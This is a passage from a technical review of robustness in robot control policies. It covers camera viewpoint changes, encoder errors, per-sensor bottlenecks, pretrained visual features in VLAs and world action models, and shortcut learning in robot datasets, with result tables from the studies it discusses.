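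The method also requires someone to demonstrate each task again after the camera moves, so it is not zero-shot. With the adapted encoder, success was 94.6% after small camera movements and 87.9% after large ones. The researchers report consistent success on five tasks with a real arm after one demonstration, but give no success rates.

In a two-dimensional plot of the features, those from the new camera form a separate cluster before adaptation. After adaptation, they lie beside the training features but do not fully overlap them. Such plots distort distances, but if this one is roughly right, a classifier could still tell the two cameras apart. In that case, the policy recovered even though the two sets of features lacked the small total variation distance that the simplest transfer guarantee requires.

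### Giving a driving policy the camera's position

Carmakers mount cameras at different heights and angles on different models, and collecting new driving data for each one is expensive. Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, tried to avoid this by using geometry. Their planner estimates the depth at each pixel and calculates where that point lies relative to the car:

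position = camera rotation × (ray through the pixel × depth) + camera position

In principle, a kerb then has the same coordinates whichever camera records it. The planner adds these coordinates to its image features, so the coordinates are not a strict bottleneck.

The planner World4Drive already used such coordinates. Hashimoto and colleagues replaced its depth network with Depth Anything 3 and also gave the planner the new network's internal features. They trained the planner with one camera arrangement, then tested it on street scenes re-rendered from other camera positions. The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. VR-Drive is a rival planner whose training included images rendered from many camera positions.

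| Camera change | World4Drive | With Depth Anything 3 | VR-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 m | 0.49 m | 0.60 m |
| Pitch +5° | 0.83 m | 0.54 m | 0.60 m |
| Pitch −10° | 0.64 m | 0.69 m | 0.70 m |
| Raised 1 m | 1.06 m | 0.63 m | 0.69 m |
| Lowered 0.7 m | 5.01 m | 0.90 m | 0.69 m |
| Moved 1 m along the car | 7.10 m | 6.61 m | 0.72 m |

Geometry helped considerably when the cameras were mounted higher or lower, but hardly at all when they were mounted further forward or back on the car. Replacing the depth network without passing on its internal features made four of the five shifted results worse, so most of the benefit came from those features. VR-Drive had fewer collisions than the geometric planner in every row of the results table.

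To find the cause of the 6.61 m error, Hashimoto and colleagues kept the shifted images but calculated the coordinates as if the cameras had never moved. The error fell to 0.51 m because the planner had trained only with coordinates from the original camera arrangement. An encoder can therefore cause a failure by producing an accurate description unlike those in the policy's training data, and a better depth map would not prevent this.

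The path error is a weak measure of driving ability. A network that received only the car's own state had an error of 0.29 m in every row, lower than any of the planners that used cameras. Because this network receives no images, it is unaffected by moving a camera and unable to detect a pedestrian. No car follows the planned path in this test, so a planner can score well by predicting that the driver will continue as before.

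### Learning to recover from a wrong position

When the encoder's estimate is wrong, the policy may still detect the error and correct its movement. In *IntervenGen*, Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robot arms to do this. The policies received object positions instead of images, and in three of the tasks the researchers added errors of up to 4 cm in each direction.

Demonstrations recorded under these errors are of limited use. The person can see the object and moves straight to it, so the recordings contain no examples of missing and then recovering. The IntervenGen method generates such examples:

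1. The policy acts on wrong positions, and a person takes over when it makes a mistake. Ten such corrections are enough.
2. The simulator moves the object and draws a new position error. The policy runs until an unwanted contact shows that it has made a mistake.
3. A program selects one of the human corrections, shifts and rotates it to fit the object's true position, and replays it.
4. If the task succeeds, the program keeps the correction. After collecting 1,000 of them, the researchers retrain the policy on these and its original demonstrations.

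| Data added to the original training | Nut onto peg | Two-part assembly | Coffee pod into machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| 10 human corrections | 40% | 6% | 10% |
| 1,000 demonstrations generated from 10 | 64% | 16% | 18% |
| 1,000 corrections of the 10 original mistakes | 86% | 52% | 42% |
| 1,000 corrections of new mistakes | 98% | 70% | 80% |

Each figure is the best result among 40 saved versions of a policy, so all are somewhat inflated, but the differences between them are large. The last two rows show that variety in the mistakes matters as well as variety in the scenes.

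Recovery also requires a signal that reveals the error. In these three tasks, the simulator gave every policy the object's true position on contact, as a substitute for a touch or force sensor. When Hoque and colleagues gave only the point of contact in the nut task, success fell from 98% to 90%. When they gave only the direction to the target in the assembly task, success fell from 70% to 66%. Sometimes the robot already has such a signal. In another task, the gripper closed completely when it missed the object, and this was enough for the policy to recover.

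A real arm controlled by a policy trained in simulation grasped a block in 9 of 10 trials despite errors in its position estimates. It succeeded in 5 trials with generated demonstrations and in none without the added data. This approach suits tasks in which a robot can safely touch the wrong place while finding an object's true position. It doesn't suit a drone flying among trees, which would probably crash if it touched one.

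### Replacing an elevation map with depth images

A walking robot can also tolerate some contact. In *Parkour in the wild*, Rudin, He and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to cross rubble and noticed that it sometimes hit a table before starting to crouch. They concluded that the policy had learned to detect obstacles through the robot's body when its vision failed.

Their group's previous system had a separate perception module, which reconstructed the terrain in three dimensions and converted it to an elevation map. Such a map stores one ground height for each location, which is convenient for choosing footholds. Rudin and colleagues stopped using it for several reasons:

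- An elevation map cannot represent the space under a table or other overhang.
- Building the map requires an accurate estimate of the robot's own movement, which is hard to obtain while it jumps and climbs.
- The reconstruction network filled in hidden parts of regular obstacles well, but guessed poorly in irregular rubble.
- Converting the reconstruction to a map lost detail, and each module took considerable effort to develop.

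The new policy receives images from four depth cameras, with each image reduced to 48 by 32 pixels. Depth images are still an intermediate representation, but they are a looser bottleneck than the map and leave more interpretation to the policy.

To prepare the policy for the flaws in real depth images, the researchers added similar flaws to the simulated ones. They removed or shuffled pixels near edges, cut slowly changing holes, blanked a strip on the left to imitate the cameras' blind spot, and blurred the result. They also varied each camera's delay.

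The policy first imitated expert policies that used nearly perfect elevation maps, then continued training with reinforcement learning. The climbing expert stopped too close to a box for the cameras to see its top. During reinforcement learning, the new policy learned to stop farther away and tilt the robot's body so that the top came into view. An elevation map in simulation does not depend on the robot's posture, so a policy trained on one would gain nothing from this behavior.

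Using depth images directly also had drawbacks. In simulation, the policy copied the experts less accurately from depth images than from maps, even when it had memory. If the robot stood for a few seconds with a box too close for its cameras, the policy lost track of the box and walked into it.

Rudin and colleagues also write that, with the combined system, they could no longer tell poor perception from poor movement or tune the two separately. With an elevation map, an engineer can compare the map with the real ground. If the map is correct and the foot still lands in the wrong place, the walking policy is at fault. Hashimoto and colleagues could locate their planner's failure because the coordinates were an explicit quantity that they could replace without changing anything else.

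It is hard to judge from this paper how much robustness the researchers gained in return. The robot crossed real rubble, tall grass and reflective surfaces, but the paper gives no success rates for these trials and no results for a map-based policy on the same ground.

### A bottleneck for each sensor

A policy with two sensors can compare them, but it needs a way to weigh them against each other. Du, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Imitation Learning for End-to-End Mobile Manipulation*, used the VIB penalty for this. Their robot opened office doors using a colour image and a depth image, each with its own encoder, bottleneck and action prediction. An image's penalty, called its rate, tends to be high when the image is unlike most of the training data, so they gave more weight to the prediction with the lower rate.

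With two sensors, their preferred rule is

weight of depth = 1 / (1 + exp(depth rate − colour rate))

If the depth image has a rate of 10 natural units and the colour image has a rate of 12, the depth image gets 88% of the weight. A gentler rule whose weights also add up to 1 would give it 55%.

They trained on 2,068 real and about 500 simulated demonstrations, then ran 300 real trials per policy on ten doors, four of which were not in the training data.

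| Policy | All doors | Four new doors |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80% | 87% |
| Depth | 77% | 75% |
| Both, joined into one vector | 75% | 69% |
| Both with bottlenecks, joined | 96% | 98% |
| Both with bottlenecks, weighted by rate | 96% | 94% |
| Depth part of the weighted policy | 98% | 97% |
| Colour part of the weighted policy | 74% | 67% |

Adding a second sensor did not help without bottlenecks, but with them the joined policy's success rose by 21 points. This is some of the stronger evidence for compression on a physical robot, because the policies without bottlenecks had the same architecture apart from the noisy code. However, those policies came from an earlier paper, so conditions in the offices may have differed.

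The case for the weighting rule is weaker. Simply joining the compressed codes worked equally well, and always following depth would have worked slightly better. Du and colleagues argue that the rule correctly selected the stronger sensor, but a rule that always favoured depth would have produced much the same result.

A high rate also does not necessarily mean a sensor is faulty. Both rates rose when the robot reached for the door handle, the hardest part of the task, although both cameras were working. A camera that froze during the approach would keep sending a familiar image, so its rate would stay low and the rule could give it most of the weight.

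### Training each input to work alone

*DIPOLE* (Tang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) combines colour images with point clouds differently. A network with two inputs often relies on whichever is easier to learn from and neglects the other. To counter this, DIPOLE hides each input independently 20% of the time during training, so the policy receives both inputs in 64% of training steps, only one in 32%, and neither in 4%. When both are present, each can adjust how the network uses the other.

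One experiment tested how hiding inputs affects policies on a simulated box-closing task. The policies in each column trained with the type of variation named in that column. The figures are for settings held out from training, with 100 trials each.

| Policy | No added variation | Materials and table angle | Also camera position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs, hidden at random | 97% | 95% | 95% |
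| Both inputs, never hidden | 80% | 67% | 93% |
| Colour only | 52% | 20% | 32% |
| Point cloud only | 60% | 77% | 38% |

Hiding inputs helped most when materials and the table angle varied. Combining the inputs was useful even without hiding any. In the last column, the combined policy succeeded 93% of the time without hiding, while neither input alone exceeded 38%. This contradicts Tang and colleagues' statement that, without hiding, the combined policy performs no better than the stronger single input.

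On a real robot, DIPOLE and the point-cloud policy passed a test under continuously changing coloured lights, while the colour policy failed. This result is consistent with geometry compensating for unreliable colour. These were pass-or-fail demonstrations with no reported number of trials.

The experiments did not include a sensor that stopped working. Both inputs also came from the same depth camera, so a covered lens or a knock to the camera could corrupt both at once. Training with hidden inputs should help if the robot can detect a missing input and replace it with zeros, as in training. A wrong input that looks normal is harder to handle. Robust predictable control also has to detect that an input is missing before it can replace it with a prediction.

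### Choosing between the remedies

Training the policy on the encoder's real errors is the remedy with the best support. Müller and colleagues' truck and Loquercio and colleagues' drone both learned from imperfect encoder outputs, and IntervenGen's large gains came from training the policy in what to do after an error. But this remedy requires engineers to know what the errors look like. Too much simulated noise can also make a policy imprecise, and Rudin and colleagues suggest making their noise less aggressive.

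If the encoder passes on its uncertainty, the policy could adjust its behaviour before it makes a mistake. Suppose a gripper has 1 cm of clearance on each side of a cup, and position errors follow a normal distribution. The grasp fits about 95% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.5 cm, but only about 38% of the time if it is 2 cm. A policy that receives the standard deviation along with the position could grasp immediately in the first case and take another measurement in the second. But this requires the encoder's uncertainty estimate to increase when its position estimate becomes less reliable, and an encoder trained only in normal conditions may output 0.5 cm in both cases.

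Redundant inputs don't require the encoder to estimate its own error, but they help only if the sensors fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two sensors fails 5% of the time and the robot can work with either one. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together 0.25% of the time. If a shared cause, such as a covered camera housing, disables both 4% of the time, they fail together at least that often. An extra input also gives nuisance factors another way to affect the action, so a force sensor may be a safer addition to a depth-based policy than a colour image. The force sensor can reveal a misplaced cup without making the policy sensitive to wall colour.

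## Comparisons with pretrained features and varied training data

In several recent experiments, adding a second description of the same camera image made a policy more robust. It should have made the policy more fragile if an extra input only gave nuisance factors another way to affect the action. Robustness may therefore come from an encoder's broad pretraining or from variety in the policy's training data, and depend little on the input being narrow. Many earlier results fit all three explanations. The frozen encoders in Mallak and Maalouf's driving study had been trained on large image collections, and the mid-level encoders that beat domain randomisation on a simulated arm had extra supervision on images from the arm's simulator.

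### Which pretrained encoders are robust

*What Makes Pre-trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 frozen encoders. Four came from projects on robot manipulation or control and had been trained mostly on videos of people handling objects. A small network learned from ten demonstrations to turn each encoder's features and the robot's joint readings into actions. The researchers trained 60 policies per encoder, one for each combination of ten simulated tasks, two camera angles and three training runs. They then changed the lighting or the textures, or added one, three or nine irrelevant objects.

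The manipulation encoders did well in the training scenes, but the best of them ranked only seventh of the 15 overall. One manipulation encoder's average success fell from 39.9% to 6.6% under shift. The amount of pretraining data did not explain the ranking. Three of the four manipulation encoders were trained on more than four million images, and most of the other encoders on ImageNet's 1.2 million. DINOv2, a compressed copy of a network trained on 142 million images, did worse than the original DINO both with and without shift.

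Among the ten vision transformer encoders, how well the attention picked out objects in ordinary photographs was a better predictor of robustness. Burns and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which is the area shared by the attention map and the true object, divided by the area covered by at least one of them. If the attention covers 60 patches, the object covers 50 and they share 40, the index is 40/70, or 57%. Encoders with a high index also coped best with added objects. Accuracy at classifying photographs and a preference for shape over texture were both poor predictors for these transformers.

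An encoder that separates objects from their background partly serves the same purpose as an object-centric bottleneck, without limiting the input. But the correlation between this separation and robustness may exist because varied pretraining images produce both. DINO and MoCo v3, which did well under shift, were pretrained on images with random changes to colour and sharpness, while the two versions of the manipulation encoder MVP were not.

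On a real robot, after the lighting and the position of a screwdriver changed, a policy that started from MoCo v3 picked up the screwdriver in 4 of 10 attempts, while one that started from MVP, a network of the same size, never did. Two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 9% of the time.

### Adding features without removing the image

A world action model is a policy that predicts future video along with its actions. It usually builds on a pretrained video generator, which represents each frame by a code designed for reconstructing the image. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) keeps that code and adds features from 13 frozen encoders, one encoder at a time. This tests whether a richer representation, rather than a narrower one, improves robustness, because everything in the original code, including wall colour, can still affect the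 action.

Adding features from any of the 13 encoders raised average success on LIBERO-Plus, from 74.7% to between 77.5% and 84.0% depending on the encoder. The added features did not reduce success under normal conditions. On ordinary LIBERO, average success was 97.9% without them and 98.0% to 99.1% with them.

IronMan, the policy with a variational bottleneck on its video features, had a similar baseline of 73.4% on the same benchmark. The table compares its gains with those from adding DINOv3, the best single encoder. Each gain is relative to the policy's own baseline.

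| Change in LIBERO-Plus | IronMan's bottleneck | Added DINOv3 features |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 17.0 points | 19.4 points |
| Camera position | 14.6 points | 13.0 points |
| Lighting | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Background | 1.1 points | 21.9 points |
| Object layout | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Instruction | −0.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Robot's starting pose | −1.2 points | 4.7 points |
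| Overall | 5.7 points | 9.3 points |

The two policies differ in many other ways, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the gap for backgrounds is too large to dismiss. IronMan's bottleneck learned what to discard from LIBERO's own scenes, which contain few backgrounds. DINOv3 was pretrained on photographs of many surfaces, and a penalty on bits cannot supply that variety.

The nine encoders that the researchers classed as general-purpose averaged 82.2%, and the four trained for segmentation, geometry or interaction averaged 80.0%. Four encoders drawn at random from the 13 would average 80.0% or less about 3.5% of the time, so the difference is probably real, though small. The weakest encoder, VideoMAE V2, was in the general-purpose group. A general-purpose encoder also had the top score under each of the seven changes, but that group was more than twice as large. The result for camera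 changes is more informative. The geometry encoder reached 62.4%, slightly below DINOv3's 64.2%, so an engineer who chose geometric features specifically for moved cameras would have gained nothing over the default.

How the features entered the model mattered more than which encoder produced them. These are averages over all 13 encoders:

| How the model used the features | Average success on LIBERO-Plus |
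|---|---|
| Not at all | 74.7% |
| The action network looks up the current features | 74.7% |
| Added to each video token, and the model predicts future ones | 81.5% |
| Separate tokens, and the model predicts future ones | 72.7% |
| Separate network that predicts future ones | 76.4% |

Giving the action network access to richer features had no effect on average by itself. A further test with DINOv3 suggests that prediction is the main cause of the improvement. A version that received the current features but did not predict future ones succeeded 76.5% of the time. A version that predicted future features without receiving the current ones reached 81.9%, close to the full model's 84.0%. In use, the prediction-only version takes all its visual information from the original code, so a richer input cannot explain its gain of 7.2 points. Learning to predict the features must have changed how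 the model uses information it already had. Learning to produce plans had a similar effect in VLA-OS.

Adding more encoders raised success only slightly further, and the best combination, which used four, reached 87.7%. Some combinations lowered success. For example, adding C-RADIOv4, an encoder trained partly to imitate DINOv3, reduced it from 84.0% to 78.6%. On a real robot, a model with three added encoders completed two more trials out of 20 than the baseline on each of three tasks. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the trials did not isolate any distribution shift.

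In *JEPA-VLA*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2026) extended existing VLAs with features from V-JEPA 2, an encoder that learned to predict hidden parts of videos. They first trained networks to decode what the features contain. The networks estimated the positions of the robot and the relevant objects more accurately from V-JEPA 2 features than from DINOv2 or SigLIP features, but estimated the lighting and background less accurately. The V-JEPA 2 features were thus closer to both sufficiency and invariance.

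The policy improved even though it still received its usual image tokens, which meant these features could not make it invariant to anything. The success rate of a basic VLA trained on a tenth of the LIBERO data rose from 61.7% to 69.1% in normal scenes and from 18.9% to 25.6% on LIBERO-Plus. The share of normal-scene success that it retained on LIBERO-Plus rose from 31% to 37%, so the gain was not just a general improvement in performance. Success rose by 13.8 points with new backgrounds and 11.7 with new lighting, but by only 0.3 after camera changes and not at all under sensor noise.

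V-JEPA 2 received the two latest frames, so it may also have supplied information about motion that the baseline's single image lacked. The tests on a real arm are too small to add much evidence. Miao and colleagues report that success under new lighting rose from 0% to 100%, but another entry is 66.7%, so there may have been as few as three trials per change.

### Shaping the representation during training

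Some methods use a pretrained encoder only while the policy learns. The world action model researchers tested one of these too. They added a penalty that falls as the model's internal features come to resemble the encoder's:

penalty = 1 − average cosine similarity

The cosine similarity is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The encoder is needed only during training, so the policy runs as fast as before.

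Averaged over the 13 encoders, this alignment raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 74.7% to 76.2%. It helped mainly with visual changes, raising success by 5.5 points under sensor noise and 3.7 after camera changes. Success rose by only 0.6 points with reworded instructions and fell by about a point when the robot's starting pose or the object layout changed. One would expect this, since an image encoder provides no information about wording or about how to reach from an unfamiliar pose. Varying the strength of the penalty and the layer it applied to left the average over five encoders almost unchanged.

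Sun and colleagues' attention penalty, which also leaves the policy's input unrestricted, had a much larger effect on performance in cluttered scenes. Their mask network identified which parts of each scene the task involved, which is more specific information than general visual features provide.

### Diversity and fragmentation in robot data

Neither an open nor a restricted input helps much if nothing in the training data favours the right cue. RoboTwin 2.0 allows a rough comparison between better features and more varied data. A VLA that Miao and colleagues trained on 50 demonstrations per task, all in clean scenes, succeeded 9.3% of the time in randomised scenes, and V-JEPA 2 features raised this to 17.7%. The world action model was trained on 550 demonstrations per task, 500 of them in randomised scenes. With no added encoder, it averaged 90.6% over clean and randomised scenes, which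 implies at least 81% in the randomised ones. Adding three encoders raised the average by only 2.2 points. The models, task selections and amounts of data differed, but pretrained features evidently add less once the demonstrations are varied.

Size alone does not guarantee variety. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. They chose 27 of its sub-datasets, took the first image of each recording, and computed its features with DINOv2 and SigLIP. Their measure of variety within a sub-dataset is

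diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t × d²)

where d is the distance between the features of two randomly chosen images and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. If all the images are identical, the diversity is 1. With t = 20, it is about 148 if every pair has a squared distance of 0.25, and about 22,000 if every pair has a squared distance of 0.5.

By this measure, the robot sub-datasets were several orders of magnitude less diverse than common image collections. The exponential exaggerates the gap, as the example shows, but the robot data are clearly less diverse. Applying the same formula to pairs from different sub-datasets gives their disparity. Xing and colleagues divide disparity by diversity to measure fragmentation, the degree to which a collection consists of tight clusters with little between them.

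Fragmentation creates shortcuts even when no laboratory introduces one. Suppose one laboratory films only cups, from the left, and another films only bowls, from the right. In the combined data, the camera position reveals the object. Xing and colleagues measure such a link by the mutual information between a relevant factor u and an irrelevant factor v, divided by the average of their entropies. For two equally large sub-datasets with no values in common, this equals

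4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within each sub-dataset, in bits. In the example C is 0 and the measure is 1. If each laboratory used four objects and four camera positions of its own, equally often and in every combination, C would be 8 and the measure would be 1/3. The camera position would still provide one bit, the identity of the laboratory, but naming one of eight objects takes three bits, so a policy would have to find the other two elsewhere.

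They also state an upper limit for overlapping sub-datasets, which is zero when both contain the same objects and camera positions. This limit does not hold in general. Suppose the first laboratory films from the left 90% of the time and films cups 90% of the time, independently, while the second does each 10% of the time. The limit is zero, but camera position and object share about 0.32 bits of information in the combined data. In the proof, they treat any value that occurs in both sub-datasets as equally common in both, but overlap removes the shortcut only when the proportions also match.

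### Breaking the link between camera and task

Xing and colleagues then deliberately built such shortcuts into LIBERO data. One sub-dataset paired certain bowl positions with one range of camera angles, and another paired different positions with a different range. They trained a diffusion policy without language input, a small VLA and the pretrained VLA π0, then tested them with the pairings swapped. With narrow, well-separated camera ranges, all three followed the camera angle and never succeeded, so large-scale robot pretraining had not protected π0. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together eventually produced some successes in every model. Because the researchers chose camera ranges near the point where behaviour changed, the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not how large it would be in other data.

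More variety also lowered performance in one case. Raising the number of camera angles from two to ten by giving every task its own angle reduced the small VLA's success on swapped pairings to zero. Each new angle had become another clue to the task, so the number of viewpoints alone was a misleading measure of the dataset's quality.

Their remedy is to add recordings that connect the clusters. On a real arm, π0 learned one instruction from the left camera and another from the right, with 20 demonstrations of each. When the cameras were swapped, it often carried out the instruction it had learned with that camera instead of the one it was given. The researchers then added a third object, filmed from both cameras. The first two objects were still tied to their cameras, but the camera alone no longer determined the task, so the policy had to use the instruction.

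| Training data for π0 | Success with swapped cameras | Shortcut score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 20% | 0.60 |
| With a third object filmed from both cameras | 75% | 0 |
| With generated images from the other camera | 55% | 0.15 |

People assigned the shortcut scores by watching videos. The success rates are consistent with 20 trials per row, and with that few trials, two equally good policies would show a gap as large as the one between 20% and 55% about 5% of the time. Adding the third object also added demonstrations, and the experiment had no control with the same number of extra demonstrations of the first two objects. The generated images are easier to obtain, but someone must first suspect that the camera is the problem. Pomerleau had faced the same problem with the ditch beside the road, and he also changed the training data.

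### Perturbing the inputs that carry a shortcut

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbot*, target three shortcuts in VLAs. A robot may reach for whatever is close to its wrist camera, perform the usual action on a familiar object despite a different verb, or lift its gripper after closing it on nothing. In successful demonstrations these habits are always right, so more of the same demonstrations would not correct them. The method makes three changes to the training data:

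- Image editing inserts irrelevant objects into the wrist view, away from the path of the grasp, so that the recorded action remains correct.
- Detailed captions name the object, its position and the exact operation.
- Segments of random movement and failed attempts join the data, with labels that describe what the robot actually did in them.

π0.5 was trained with each change, and every version was tested on the same 50 real pick-and-place cases. Two more sets of 50 trials provoked particular mistakes. The ranges are 95% bootstrap intervals.

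| Training | Success in the 50 cases | Diverted by an object near the wrist camera | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% ± 14 | 68% ± 13 | 82% ± 11 |
| Random noise and missing inputs | 44% ± 14 | 60% ± 14 | 82% ± 11 |
| Inserted objects only | 52% ± 14 | 36% ± 13 | 80% ± 11 |
| Captions only | 54% ± 14 | 62% ± 14 | 78% ± 11 |
| Relabelled segments only | 56% ± 14 | 64% ± 13 | 44% ± 14 |
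| All three changes | 84% ± 10 | 20% ± 11 | 24% ± 12 |

The full method is clearly better than ordinary training. The intervals are too wide to rank the three changes by overall success, and they don't include variation between training runs. The two columns of mistakes are more informative, because the inserted objects and the relabelled segments each mainly reduced the mistake they were meant to address. Random noise, which requires no knowledge of the shortcut, improved the result by only one case out of 50. If an engineer had not thought of empty grasps, the robot would probably still have made them.

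Liu and colleagues also propose a score that can be computed without running the robot. For each type of input they make some edits that should leave the action alone and others that should change it by a known amount. If R is the relative size of the unwanted response and S is the share of the required change that the policy makes, both between 0 and 1, the score is

2 × S × (1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

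A policy that ignores an input has R = 0, which looks like perfect robustness, but it scores zero because S is also 0. ACT ignored its instructions in *Colosseum V2*, so it would score zero here. On visual edits, ordinary training scored 0.28 and the full method scored 0.62. The score would also work for a policy with a bottleneck, where a high R shows a failure of invariance and a low S suggests that the encoder dropped something the task needs.

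### What each approach asks of the engineer

| Approach | What engineers must know beforehand | Main cost | Shifts nobody planned for | Success in the original conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed narrow input | What the task needs | A reliable encoder for it | Harmless if they alter only what the encoder discards | Falls if the input omits something useful |
| Compressed code | How strongly to compress | Tuning the penalty | Good under noise, weak for new backgrounds in IronMan | Often somewhat lower in reinforcement learning |
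| Added pretrained features | Little | Usually a second encoder running on the robot | Gains under all seven LIBERO-Plus changes with DINOv3 | Same or higher |
| Alignment during training | Little | Longer training | Small gains, mostly visual | About the same |
| Varied or edited data | Which factors act as shortcuts | Recording or generating data | Little evidence outside the factors varied | Higher with Perturbot, lower with randomised colours on the simulated arm |

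Adding pretrained features seems to be the easiest way to protect a policy against an unknown shift, provided the robot has enough computing power. The evidence for this advantage comes partly from a benchmark of everyday visual changes, which resemble the photographs that the encoders learned from. A designed input or new data might work better for thermal images or images from inside a pipe.

The evidence behind the rows varies in quality. The world action model study held the demonstrations, base model and training schedule fixed, but trained each version only once. Burns and colleagues held the policy network and demonstrations fixed, but most of their encoders differed in architecture, pretraining data and image alterations at once. The exceptions were three pairs that differed only in architecture. The transformer was much more robust than the convolutional network in two of these pairs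 and about equally robust in the third. Perturbot's relabelled segments added recordings that the ordinary policy did not have.

None of these experiments compares a rich input with a narrow one while holding the pretraining fixed. The world action model study lacked only a version whose action network receives the DINOv3 features without the original code. Removing the code from the whole model would make the comparison unfair, because the video generator depends on it. But where the features have their own tokens, researchers could hide the code's tokens from the action network alone.
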